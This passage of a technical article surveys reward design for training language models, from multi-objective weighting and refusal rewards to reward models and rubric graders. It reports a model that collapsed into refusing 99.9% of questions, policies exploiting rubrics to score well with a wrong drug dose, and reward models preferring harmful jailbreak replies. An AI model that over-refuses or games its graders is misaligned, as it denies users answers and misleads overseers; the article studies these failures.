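(t·Y with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), X with probability γ(t)/(1+γ(t)))

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if its utility function has the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t is the current step, h is the rest of the history, and an empty history has utility zero. The reward r(t) depends only on the current step, and placing t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in utility between them by γ(t).

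Text easily breaks this axiom. After the opening "Once upon a time", a glass moon can be better than a rocky one in the next sentence, though the rocky moon might be better without that opening. Multiplying a difference in value by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink it but can't reverse it, so a grader that scored each sentence without seeing the others couldn't apply both standards. A grader that reads the whole answer can apply both, so the fifth axiom matters mainly for agents that receive a separate reward for each step.

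#### What scalar rewards can do with averages

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study an agent that moves between states and receives several rewards for each action. An objective ranks policies by the expected total of each reward. They prove, as their main theorem, that if a single reward that depends only on the current state and action ranks all policies as the objective does, then so does some weighted sum of the original rewards. They compare this to Harsanyi's theorem in social choice theory, under which, if a group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

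They require the reward to rank all policies correctly because training seldom finds the best one. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable scalar reward would exist for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

The theorem is about sequences, but a sequence can consist of one action, so the theorem also covers averages over single answers. It doesn't rule out scoring each answer by the lower of its two scores, because that rule depends on more than the average of each score. The table compares the theorem's corollaries with what a scalar can do for finished answers.

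| Goal | Can a scalar rank finished answers this way? | Can a scalar rank policies this way by their averages? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest weighted sum | Yes | Yes |
| Highest score on the weaker standard | Yes | Only if one standard has the lowest average under every policy |
| Strict priority | Yes, if the first standard is pass or fail | No, if at least two standards are neither trivial, equivalent nor opposite |
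| A minimum on one standard, then the most of another | Yes | Only if the two standards rank policies identically, no policy exceeds the minimum, or every policy meets it |

Abel and colleagues object most to the completeness axiom, since it excludes goals with incomparable values, and they mention the economist Robert Aumann's earlier criticism that it demands too much of the person who holds the preferences. They would not abandon reward, but they want researchers to know what they give up by using it and to remain open to other ways of stating goals. Under the axioms, a developer who scores whole answers can still use minimums, products and thresholds within an answer. The weighted sum is a common choice because it is convenient.

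### Constraints, priorities and adjustable weights

A developer who knows how much accuracy is enough can set a constraint instead of a weight. To maximise voice while keeping average accuracy at or above c, training can use a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which acts as an adjustable price for accuracy:

maximise E[r₂] + λ(E[r₁] − c), with λ ≥ 0

After each update of the policy, training raises the weight λ if average accuracy is below the target c and lowers it if accuracy is above c. The policy is still maximising a weighted sum at each step, but the developer sets the target and training finds the weight.

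Finding the right λ can be hard. Suppose the model can write only monologues A and B, and c is 0.9. Without a penalty for drifting, the best policy writes only B when λ is below 1 and only A when λ is above 1, so λ may swing around 1. With the penalty at β = 0.04 and a reference model that gives each monologue 50%, the odds of A over B are exp((λ − 1)/0.04), and a λ of about 1.088 gives exactly 90% A. That policy meets the constraint, but one in ten of its monologues is false. If every monologue has to be accurate enough, the grader must apply the minimum to each one, for example by giving no credit for voice to any monologue that falls short.

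Lexicographic methods rank the standards by priority. They train the model on the most important standard until it stops improving, then on the next while holding the first at or near its best level. Because measured averages fluctuate, in practice the method has to tolerate small drops in the first standard, so small losses on it can still be traded for gains on the next.

With a weighted sum, the update for one objective can also undo progress on another, and Chen and colleagues address this problem. They start from conflict-averse gradient descent, an existing method that searches near the weighted-sum update for the step that most helps the worst-off objective. They found that this correction could shift the update too far towards an objective the user cares little about, so they limit each objective's share of the correction to the user's weight for it. They report better trade-offs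 than earlier methods in summarisation and safety training on three families of models. But they also prove that any point the method converges to is a critical point of the weighted loss, where the gradient is zero, so the method improves the path of training but keeps the weighted sum as its goal.

#### One model for many weights

Weights may differ between users, and training a new model for every combination would be expensive. Several methods train one model that accepts the weights as input. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, introduced MO-ODPO, which builds on *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers y⁺ and y⁻, where a judge preferred y⁺, by minimising

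−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|p)/π_ref(y⁺|p)) − log(π(y⁻|p)/π_ref(y⁻|p))])

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Minimising this makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

Each step of MO-ODPO draws random weights, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and puts them in front of the prompt. The model produces two answers, and a separate reward model for each objective scores both. The reward models are not given the weights. The answer with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the preferred answer, y⁺. After training, a user can change the balance between objectives by changing the numbers in the prompt.

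Gupta and colleagues tested this on helpful and harmless dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated every other method's except one, which trained a separate specialist for each objective and averaged their parameters. A large language model acting as judge gave MO-ODPO win rates 3–15% higher than the alternatives. The result depended on how the weights were sampled during training. When most of the weights sampled for the dialogue task were extreme, the model could be either helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the weights guide the outcome but don't guarantee it.

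*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also puts the weights in the prompt, but its method, MOC, penalizes the model when its average rewards differ too much from the requested weights. A request for 0.3 and 0.7 thus becomes a target for the rewards themselves. The researchers considered Lagrangian methods too inefficient for a large model with many constraints, so they add the penalty to the weighted sum and recalculate the balance between the two during training.

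In a toy task where an agent could fish or gather wood, training with a weighted sum often let one objective dominate, whereas MOC stayed close to the requested proportions. On language models, He and colleagues measured the *hypervolume*, the size of the region of possible scores that a method's solutions match or beat on every objective. For humour and helpfulness, MOC reached 14.2 and the best alternative reached 6.8. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the figures were 10.2 and 9.3. The gain in control was smaller. MOC's results followed the order of the requested weights perfectly, but so did those of ordinary weighted-sum training with a separate model for each of five weightings. Reward models supplied all the scores, without human evaluation.

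*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAH-DPO, a method that instead gives the model a separate output layer, or *head*, for each standard on top of a shared network. Each head trains on pairs of answers that a judge ranked by that head's standard. When the model writes, it averages the heads' scores for the next token, with weights the user chooses.

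Shen and colleagues tested the method on a set of prompts where helpfulness and honesty favoured different answers:

| Training method | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| DPO on the pooled pairs | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| Weighted DPO | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| MAH-DPO, equal weights | 0.612 | 0.353 |

Pooling the contradictory pairs made the model worse on both standards. But weighted DPO did almost as well as separate heads (MAH-DPO), so most of the decline came from discarding the labels that showed which standard each judge had used. Separate heads had a larger advantage on mathematics problems, where the model also had to explain its solutions engagingly. Engagement rose from 0.501 to 0.873 with separate heads and to 0.737 with weighted DPO, while accuracy stayed at about 0.73 for both. Using two heads made generation about 13% slower.

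None of these three methods would reliably give the museum monologue C. MO-ODPO ranks every pair by a weighted sum. In MAH-DPO, if each answer were a single token and every head had reached its optimum, averaging the heads would give exactly the optimal policy for the weighted sum of rewards. MOC's penalty isn't a weighted sum, but it applies to average rewards, so a policy that alternates between A and B would perfectly meet a request for equal weights. All three methods do let users choose the weights after training. A museum that needs every monologue to be passable would do better with a reward that checks each one.

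### When a small reward for refusing takes over

The weight that a developer chooses may also have a very different effect from the one intended. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Ordinary training gave it 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so it had no reason to admit that it lacked evidence. They added a reward r_ref for refusing to answer:

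| Outcome | Reward | Correct answer given? | No false answer given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal | r_ref | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This reward is a weighted sum of two standards, with a weight of 1 − r_ref on answering correctly and r_ref on avoiding false answers. It also sets how well supported an answer must be, because answering scores higher than refusing only if the chance of being right is greater than r_ref. With r_ref at 0.05, a model that maximised the reward would refuse only when its chance of being right was below 5%.

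When reinforcement learning from scratch included a reward for refusing, the model refused 99.9% of the questions and got none right. Without that reward, it answered 49.3% correctly. Always refusing earns an average reward of 0.05, while the policy learned without the refusal reward earned almost ten times as much. The model therefore collapsed into refusing because training failed to find the optimal policy.

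GRPO's formula may explain this. Suppose the model gives four responses to a hard question, three wrong answers with reward 0 and one refusal with reward r_ref = 0.05. After normalisation the refusal scores about +1.73, the same as it would if r_ref were 0.9. Keeping r_ref small therefore doesn't limit how strongly refusals are reinforced in groups without a correct answer, and such groups are common before the model has learned to search. As refusals become more frequent, the model also makes fewer attempts to answer that it could learn from.

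The model's earlier training made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model that had first learned from 5,000 examples of searches by a stronger model. With r_ref at 0.2, it refused 23.9% of the questions, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 64.9%. But the share of all questions it answered correctly was 48.8%, down from 55.2% when refusals earned nothing. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data was no more reliable than rewarding refusals. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the model trained from scratch refused 52.2% of the test questions, while the one with prior training refused only 1.8%.

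Zhang and colleagues' solution is to set the reward for refusing separately for each question. They first measure how often a model trained without the option of refusing answers the question correctly. With p for that success rate, raised to 0.05 if it is lower, the basic reward for refusing is

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. Lower values make refusing less attractive. If p is 0.3, refusing earns 0.7 at γ = 1, which is more than the 0.3 that answering would earn on average. At γ = 0.2 refusing earns only 0.21, so answering is better. The break-even success rate falls from 50% to about 25%. Training also lowers the reward when the model refuses more often than these estimates predict and raises it when the model refuses less often, which counteracts a collapse while it is under way.

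With γ at 0.2, the model trained from scratch refused 24.6% of the questions and answered 45.9% correctly. Of its answers, 59.1% were correct, up from 50.0% with no reward for refusing. For the model with prior training, the share of answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments on a single small model. γ still needs tuning for each model and set of questions, and the developer has to decide how many correct answers to give up to avoid a false one.

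## How does the grader know which standard to apply?

Developers set a verifier's standard when they write its rules, and they decide which prompts it will score. A reward model learns its standard from people's choices. If people chose with different purposes in mind and the data don't record those purposes, the reward model learns a ranking that most of those people may disagree with.

### What a reward model learns from mixed judges

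The usual way to fit a reward model to judges' comparisons assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Equal scores predict that judges will split evenly between two answers. A lead of 1 predicts that 73% will choose the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 3 predicts 95%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where y⁺ is again the preferred answer. This has the same form as the DPO loss.

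The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a single scale of quality. Disagreement can also come from a hidden context, such as the judge's purpose or income. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the reward model then ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of judges who prefer an answer to each of its alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and a network that can give any answer any score.

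The argument is short. Where the loss is lowest, its slope is zero, which means that for every answer a

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a, b)

Here P(a, b) is the actual share of judges who prefer a to b, and both sums run over all the answers, with a counting as a draw against itself. The left side is the number of wins that the reward model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a really gets. Raising r(a) raises the left side, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. (A small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that the loss has a lowest point, doesn't change the ranking.)

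Suppose a hundred judges compare three new *Titanic* monologues. A is accurate but flat, B is vivid with one error, and D is an early draft of B with more errors and weaker prose. Sixty judges care about accuracy and rank them A, B, D. The other forty care about vividness and rank them B, D, A.

| Monologue | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
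| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| D | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest Borda count, although most judges prefer A to B and most prefer A to D. With these numbers, the equation above gives B a score about 0.31 higher than A's and D a score about 1.24 lower than A's. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of judges would choose B over A, but only 40% do. More data of the same kind would not correct the error, because no single set of scores fits all three comparisons.

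Without D, A beats B by sixty to forty and the reward model ranks A first, so the winner depends on a draft that no judge ranks first. In practice, the data contains whatever drafts some model happened to write, so a batch of lively but careless ones could change which of two better monologues the reward model ranks higher.

Judges can also exploit this. Suppose the forty who care about vividness really rank the monologues B, A, D. Then A averages 80% and B 70%, and A wins. If these judges falsely report that they prefer D to A, the table above applies and B wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known to give voters an incentive to misreport, and that reward models inherit this weakness.

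Comparisons also show which answer a judge prefers but not how much the difference matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose the information annoys 80% of users by 1 point each and benefits the other 20% by 20 points each. Including it is worth 3.2 points per user on average, but the reward model learns to score answers higher without it because 80% of judges prefer them that way. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. The reward model does recover it when the hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and identically distributed for every answer. A difference in standards systematically favours some answers over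 others, so it doesn't meet this condition.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Judges compared pairs of chatbot replies for a public Anthropic dataset, choosing the more helpful and honest reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves receives no label showing which standard the judges used.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on the whole, then tested all three on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each jailbreak came with a safe reply and a harmful one, and they counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher. For harmless prompts, they measured how often each model agreed with human judges about which reply was more helpful.

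| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness, but for a quarter of the jailbreaks it chose the harmful reply over the safe one. A harmful reply is often more helpful, because the safe alternative is a refusal.

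The last two rows show the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, which they call distributional preference learning. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In the simpler of two versions, it estimates a mean μ and a spread s for each answer and minimises

−log Φ((μ(y⁺) − μ(y⁻)) / √(s(y⁺)² + s(y⁻)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If judges disagree about an answer for reasons the text doesn't show, the model can fit their choices by widening the spread. The version in the table instead assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores.

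The cautious score is the first percentile of the range, meaning the answer's score would fall below it only 1% of the time. One jailbreak was a request for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The distributional model gave the harmful article a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider spread, so the article's first percentile was lower. All of the improvement came from this caution. When Siththaranjan and colleagues used the average score instead, the distributional model chose the harmful reply more often than the ordinary model did. They tested only how the reward models ranked existing replies and did not use the models to train a chatbot.

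The spread can also show that a dataset mixes standards. In the simpler version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. But no fixed threshold identifies a mixed dataset, because in the other version the figure was 53% for the harmlessness data alone.

Cautious scoring suits conflicts where one standard should be able to veto a response. It would help little with the earlier prompt "Tell me about the moon". A fairy tale and an encyclopedia entry are each useless to some users, so a cautious score would favour a mixture of the two.

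Later work has tried to give the grader the missing standard instead of estimating the disagreement. One method is to keep a label showing what each judge was asked. This worked well in Shen, Xia and colleagues' experiment on helpfulness and honesty. Without a label, the grader has to infer the standard from the prompt.

### Do reward models know what makes writing good?

Creative writing is a hard test of this, since a poem and a product manual succeed in different ways and neither has an answer key. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test with 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Two writing instructors drafted briefs for 51 kinds of writing, and twenty language models each wrote five texts for every brief. After software removed texts with serious errors, trained judges graded the rest from 0 to 3. A pair entered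 the test if at least two of three judges agreed on the better text and the grades differed by at least one point. The aim was to leave only differences of taste, such as originality and emotional effect.

Ying and colleagues report that reward models that output only a score chose the better text 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance, while those that write out their reasoning first did so 81.8% of the time. They conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors and that judging taste may require explicit reasoning.

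The two figures are not comparable, because 52.7% is an average over four reward models and two languages, while 81.8% is the best model's result in English. The table gives the overall accuracy of all seven models.

| Reward model | Reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
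| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The three reward models that reason first average about 65%, so the like-for-like gap is about 12 points rather than 29. One model accounts for most of that gap. The other two average 58%, slightly below the 59% average of RM-Mistral-7B, which outputs only a score. The two RM-R1 models with 7 billion parameters both reason first but differ by 25 points in English, so something other than reasoning, perhaps the network they started from, must account for most of that difference.

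Ying and colleagues' results for general-purpose language models also count against their explanation. They asked fourteen such models to pick the better text, and the models' average accuracy was 53.9%. Models trained specifically for reasoning did no better than the others, and the correlation between reasoning and accuracy was 0.08.

A simpler explanation is that these fourteen models didn't have the judges' standard. The human judges had separate guidelines for each genre. A script needed dialogue that fitted its characters, a biography needed accurate facts, and internet humour was supposed to break ordinary logic. The models had one instruction for every genre, which was to choose by creativity, style and emotional resonance. Nobody has tested whether giving them the judges' guidelines would close the gap, though the experiment would take few resources.

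The claim about error detection is plausible but untested. Ying and colleagues contrast the 52.7% with accuracies of up to 95% on an older benchmark that includes factual errors and unsafe answers, but that benchmark differs in many other ways. A fairer test would run the same reward models on pairs from the same pool of texts before and after removing those with errors.

Accuracy varied widely between genres, from 18.2% for AceMath-7B on Chinese poetry to 92% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on English poetry. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models rely on superficial habits that work in one genre and fail in another. But some genres have very few test pairs. Nearly all the percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only eleven pairs and that 18.2% means two correct choices. Random guessing would score that low about one time in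 thirty. The figures for English poetry fit a set of 25 pairs, so 92% would be 23 correct choices, too many to plausibly be luck.

Two further problems limit what the test can show. The better English texts averaged 1,450 words and the worse ones 840, although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length. A reward model that favors long texts could therefore score well without judging quality. Also, the English results of AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B are identical in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The safest conclusion is that most of these reward models judge creative writing poorly, for reasons the test doesn't identify.

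### Criteria written for each prompt

If a grader can't be trusted to have absorbed the right standard, a developer can write the standard down for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones. The method has four steps:

1. A strong language model reads the prompt and a reference answer, and writes a rubric of about seven or eight items.
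2. It labels each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
3. The model in training, which has 7 billion parameters, writes sixteen answers to the prompt.
4. A second language model grades each answer against the rubric, and GRPO updates the model in training.

One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but doctors start with a partial dose because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric's essential items are the formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. Its important items include an explanation of why the first dose is partial.

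Gunjal and colleagues compared grading with a rubric to asking the grading model for a score from 1 to 10 without one. Rubrics gave a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations graded against physicians' rubrics, and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt, so even within medicine the grader benefits from knowing what a particular question requires.

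A separate experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations shows where the benefit comes from.

| What the grader had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The reference answer alone gives almost two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed grading with a reference answer, but the difference was only 0.3 points. A rubric seems to help most when its author knows a good answer, but that is also when a developer needs it least. Many requests for stories or arguments have no reference answer.

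The 2025 reward model DeepSeek-GRM generates its own grading criteria. It writes principles that seem relevant to a prompt and its answers, critiques the answers against them, and then scores the answers. It can do this several times and combine the scores, and a second network can discard the worst attempts. Nobody else has to write the criteria, but nothing guarantees that they are the ones a human judge would use.

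*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds written guidance on how to choose criteria, called a *meta-rubric*. One part applies to every prompt. An automated search improved it by keeping edits that brought the grader closer to human choices on about 2,000 pairs. The other part is specific to each domain, such as programming or creative writing. People develop it by studying the grader's mistakes in that domain and adding principles to prevent them. Neither step changes the language model that does the grading.

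To compare two answers, the grader first lists the important differences between them. It then uses the meta-rubric to write weighted criteria that address those differences, and rates the answers against each other on each criterion, on a scale from −2 to 2. A program, rather than the language model, computes the weighted average. The grader repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order and records a tie if the results conflict.

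Jia and colleagues removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. The table gives the grader's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test for reward models, and on the Chinese part of PPE Preference, a set of human choices covering more than forty categories of request.

| Version of the grader | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| No list of differences | 88.9% | 80.6% |
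| No guidance for domains | – | 80.9% |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| General guidance before the automated search | 85.4% | 74.6% |

Guidance for particular domains added only 1.4 points, or about 17 of roughly 1,200 pairs. Seeing the answers before writing the criteria mattered much more. This suggests that a prompt often doesn't determine the whole standard in advance. The developer of the *Titanic* monologue may not think to mention anachronistic slang until one of the answers contains some.

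A grader that writes its criteria after seeing the answers may form a preference first and then choose criteria that justify it, a risk that Jia and colleagues acknowledge they can't eliminate. The standard can also shift between pairs. If the grader judges A against B on accuracy and B against D on voice, nothing ensures that the two results fit into one consistent ranking.

*CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) avoids that problem by fixing the criteria before the grader sees any answer. The grader reads the prompt and chooses between two evaluation protocols. For a prompt with requirements it can check separately, such as a request for a travel plan with a budget and dates, it writes a rubric of three to eight weighted items. For a prompt such as a request for a story, it lists four to seven aspects to consider. When grading, it comments on each aspect and then judges the answer as a whole,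 so a story can succeed despite a weak aspect. Under both protocols, it saves the criteria and applies them to every answer to that prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter grader on 10,000 examples of a stronger model choosing protocols and scoring answers.

Letting the grader choose its protocol appears to help a great deal, though the choice alone can hardly explain the size of the gain. On JudgeBench, which tests graders on difficult reasoning, accuracy was 62.7% when the grader always judged holistically, 67.9% when it always used a rubric, and 85.1% when it chose between them. If the two fixed protocols made mistakes independently, at least one would be right on about 88% of the items, so the grader would have to pick the right protocol almost every time to reach 85.1%. The two protocols probably fail on many of the same hard items, which would make the maximum lower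 than 88%. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the graders with fixed protocols had the same training on 10,000 examples. If they didn't, that training may account for much of the difference.

### Which graders do best on the same tests?

Several of these graders use the language model Qwen3-8B, and Jia et al. and Zhang et al. both tested them on the same three benchmarks.

| Grader based on Qwen3-8B | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
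|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only a score (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 78.2% | 73.4% | 82.6% |
| Judges directly, without criteria | 64.7% | 58.4% | 64.2% |
| Writes a rubric for every prompt | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.1% |
| Chooses a protocol (CARE-RL) | 83.2% | 85.1% | 81.8% |
| Compares answers on criteria (Open Rubric System) | 75.1% | 89.5% | 92.4% |

The second, third and fourth rows come from a random sample of 500 items, so small differences between them and the other rows mean little. Neither of the two newest methods is better on every benchmark. The Open Rubric System scores about 11 points higher on RM-Bench, which tests whether a grader notices subtle errors despite differences in style, while CARE-RL's grader scores 8 points higher on RewardBench 2. A grader with written criteria still has to be able to tell whether an answer meets them. Jia and colleagues attribute their Open Rubric System's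 weakness on RewardBench 2 mainly to questions that require following precise instructions, where the small model was right only 26.9% of the time.

The reward model that only outputs a score does better on all three tests than the one that writes a rubric for every prompt. It learned from 26 million comparisons, so a large amount of data can compensate for the lack of explicit criteria. On the Chinese part of PPE Preference, it agreed with human choices more often (76.4%) than the Open Rubric System with the same language model (73.5%) or DeepSeek-GRM with 27 billion parameters (71.1%). These results are consistent with the view that a grader needs to get the judges' standard from either written criteria or enough examples. They are hard to reconcile with a general claim that a grader must reason to judge preferences.

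Better grading matters only if it produces a better policy. Jia and colleagues trained the same policy with an ordinary reward model and with the Open Rubric System. Its average score over five tests was 68.4 with the reward model and 71.3 with the Open Rubric System. JudgeMark-v2 accounted for 72% of the gain, and the score on EQ-Bench fell by a point. The grader also needed considerable computing power, occupying 128 processors and taking 45% of the time of each training step.

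In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, replacing direct judging with the grader that chooses a protocol raised the average on open-ended chat from 42.1 to 45.0. The average for mathematics, which a verifier graded in both cases, fell from 62.3 to 62.0. The chat gain is much smaller than the 12 points that Gunjal and colleagues report on HealthBench, but the tests differ, and Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics also contained information from reference answers that direct grading lacked.

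### How a policy can exploit a rubric

A policy in training will find answers that score well for reasons the rubric's author didn't intend. In one version of their method, Gunjal and colleagues count 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, then divide the points earned by the total available. The seven items in the medical rubric above, for the bicarbonate question, add up to 5.3. An answer that met every item except the recommended dose would earn 4.3 out of 5.3, or 81%, although it would give the patient the wrong amount of the drug. If such answers are easier to write than correct ones, training will reinforce them whenever they score above the average of their group.

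Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the grading model read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. The grader can then treat a wrong dose as decisive. But the policy can also influence the grader more easily through tone or length, because no rule ties the final score to the separate items.

Listing mistakes in the rubric, an obvious defence, made no measurable difference in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. Policies scored 37.2% on HealthBench with or without these pitfall items. The researchers suggest that the language model writing the rubric can't predict which mistakes the policy will make. Mistakes are even harder to predict when the policy exploits the rubric, because the policy keeps changing in response to it.

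Jia and colleagues argue that scoring answers one at a time against a checklist encourages the policy to exploit the checklist, and they cite earlier training runs on open-ended tasks that collapsed. Their own results are consistent with this. The policy they trained with comparisons averaged 71.3 on the five tests, while one trained with the same guidance but separate scores for each answer averaged 69.4. However, less accurate grading could also lower the average, so the experiment doesn't show how much that policy exploited the checklist.

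A developer can measure exploitation by scoring the policy with a second grader that plays no part in training. If the training grader's scores keep rising while the second grader's stall or fall, the policy is exploiting the training grader. Gunjal and colleagues used the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade both training and evaluation, so any habit that GPT-4o-mini wrongly rewards would raise both scores, even though physicians wrote the evaluation rubrics. Their 7% gain on multiple-choice questions is better evidence of real improvement, because those questions have answer keys. Zhang and colleagues scored open-ended chat with three language models other than the training grader, so their gain of 2.9 points is unlikely to come only from that grader's quirks.

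Some repairs keep the rubric but stop minor items from making up for a major failure. The Open Rubric System adds checks that a program can run, such as a word limit or a set of tests, and can reject an answer that fails one. CARE-RL's grader may cap the score of an answer that is unsafe or ignores instructions. With a similar cap, the answer with the wrong dose could earn no more than, say, 20%, however well it explained its calculation. The cap works only if the grader detects the failure, so for the bicarbonate question the rubric must include the right dose.

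## How are scores from unlike graders combined in training?

A training batch may contain programs that a verifier scores 0 or 1, travel plans that a language model scores against a rubric, and stories that another grader marks out of ten. GRPO can use these scores together because it normalises each reward within the group of answers to the same prompt. The normalised reward, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly the update reinforces or discourages that answer.

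| Four answers to one prompt | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, pass or fail | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Stories, two good and two poor | 8, 8, 4, 4 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Stories, all about equally good | 8.01, 8.01, 8, 8 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

The developer never has to decide how many story marks a working program is worth. But the last row shows the price. A hundredth of a mark, which may be nothing but noise in the grader, moves the policy as strongly as the difference between a working program and a broken one. Such groups become more common as training succeeds, because most answers to a prompt are then about equally good. (If all the rewards are exactly equal, the advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect on the update.)

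Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages in the last row then shrink to ±0.005, as they should. But the stories in the second row get ±2 and the programs only ±0.5, so the size of an advantage again depends on the grader's scale.

### Adding rewards before or after normalising

When one answer has several rewards, GRPO adds them and then normalises the sum, which can discard information. Suppose a model writes two *Titanic* monologues for each of two prompts, and each monologue passes or fails on accuracy and on voice. For the first prompt, one monologue fails both tests and the other passes only on accuracy, so the sums are 0 and 1. For the second prompt, one fails both and the other passes both, so the sums are 0 and 2. GRPO normalises both pairs to −1 and +1, so the monologue that passes both tests gets no more credit than the one that passes only on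 accuracy.

In January 2026, researchers at NVIDIA proposed GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which instead normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalises the sums over the whole batch. The numbers below are for a batch with only these two prompts.

| | Sums of 0 and 1 | Sums of 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| GDPO, accuracy | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
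| GDPO, voice | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| GDPO, both added | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| GDPO, after normalising over the batch | −0.63, +0.63 | −1.26, +1.26 |

GDPO also stops the reward with the widest spread from dominating. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding raw rewards amounts to weighting each normalised reward by its standard deviation. If a group's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and its voice scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, accuracy counts ten times as much as voice, even if the developer didn't intend it. Under GDPO, both count equally unless the developer sets other weights.

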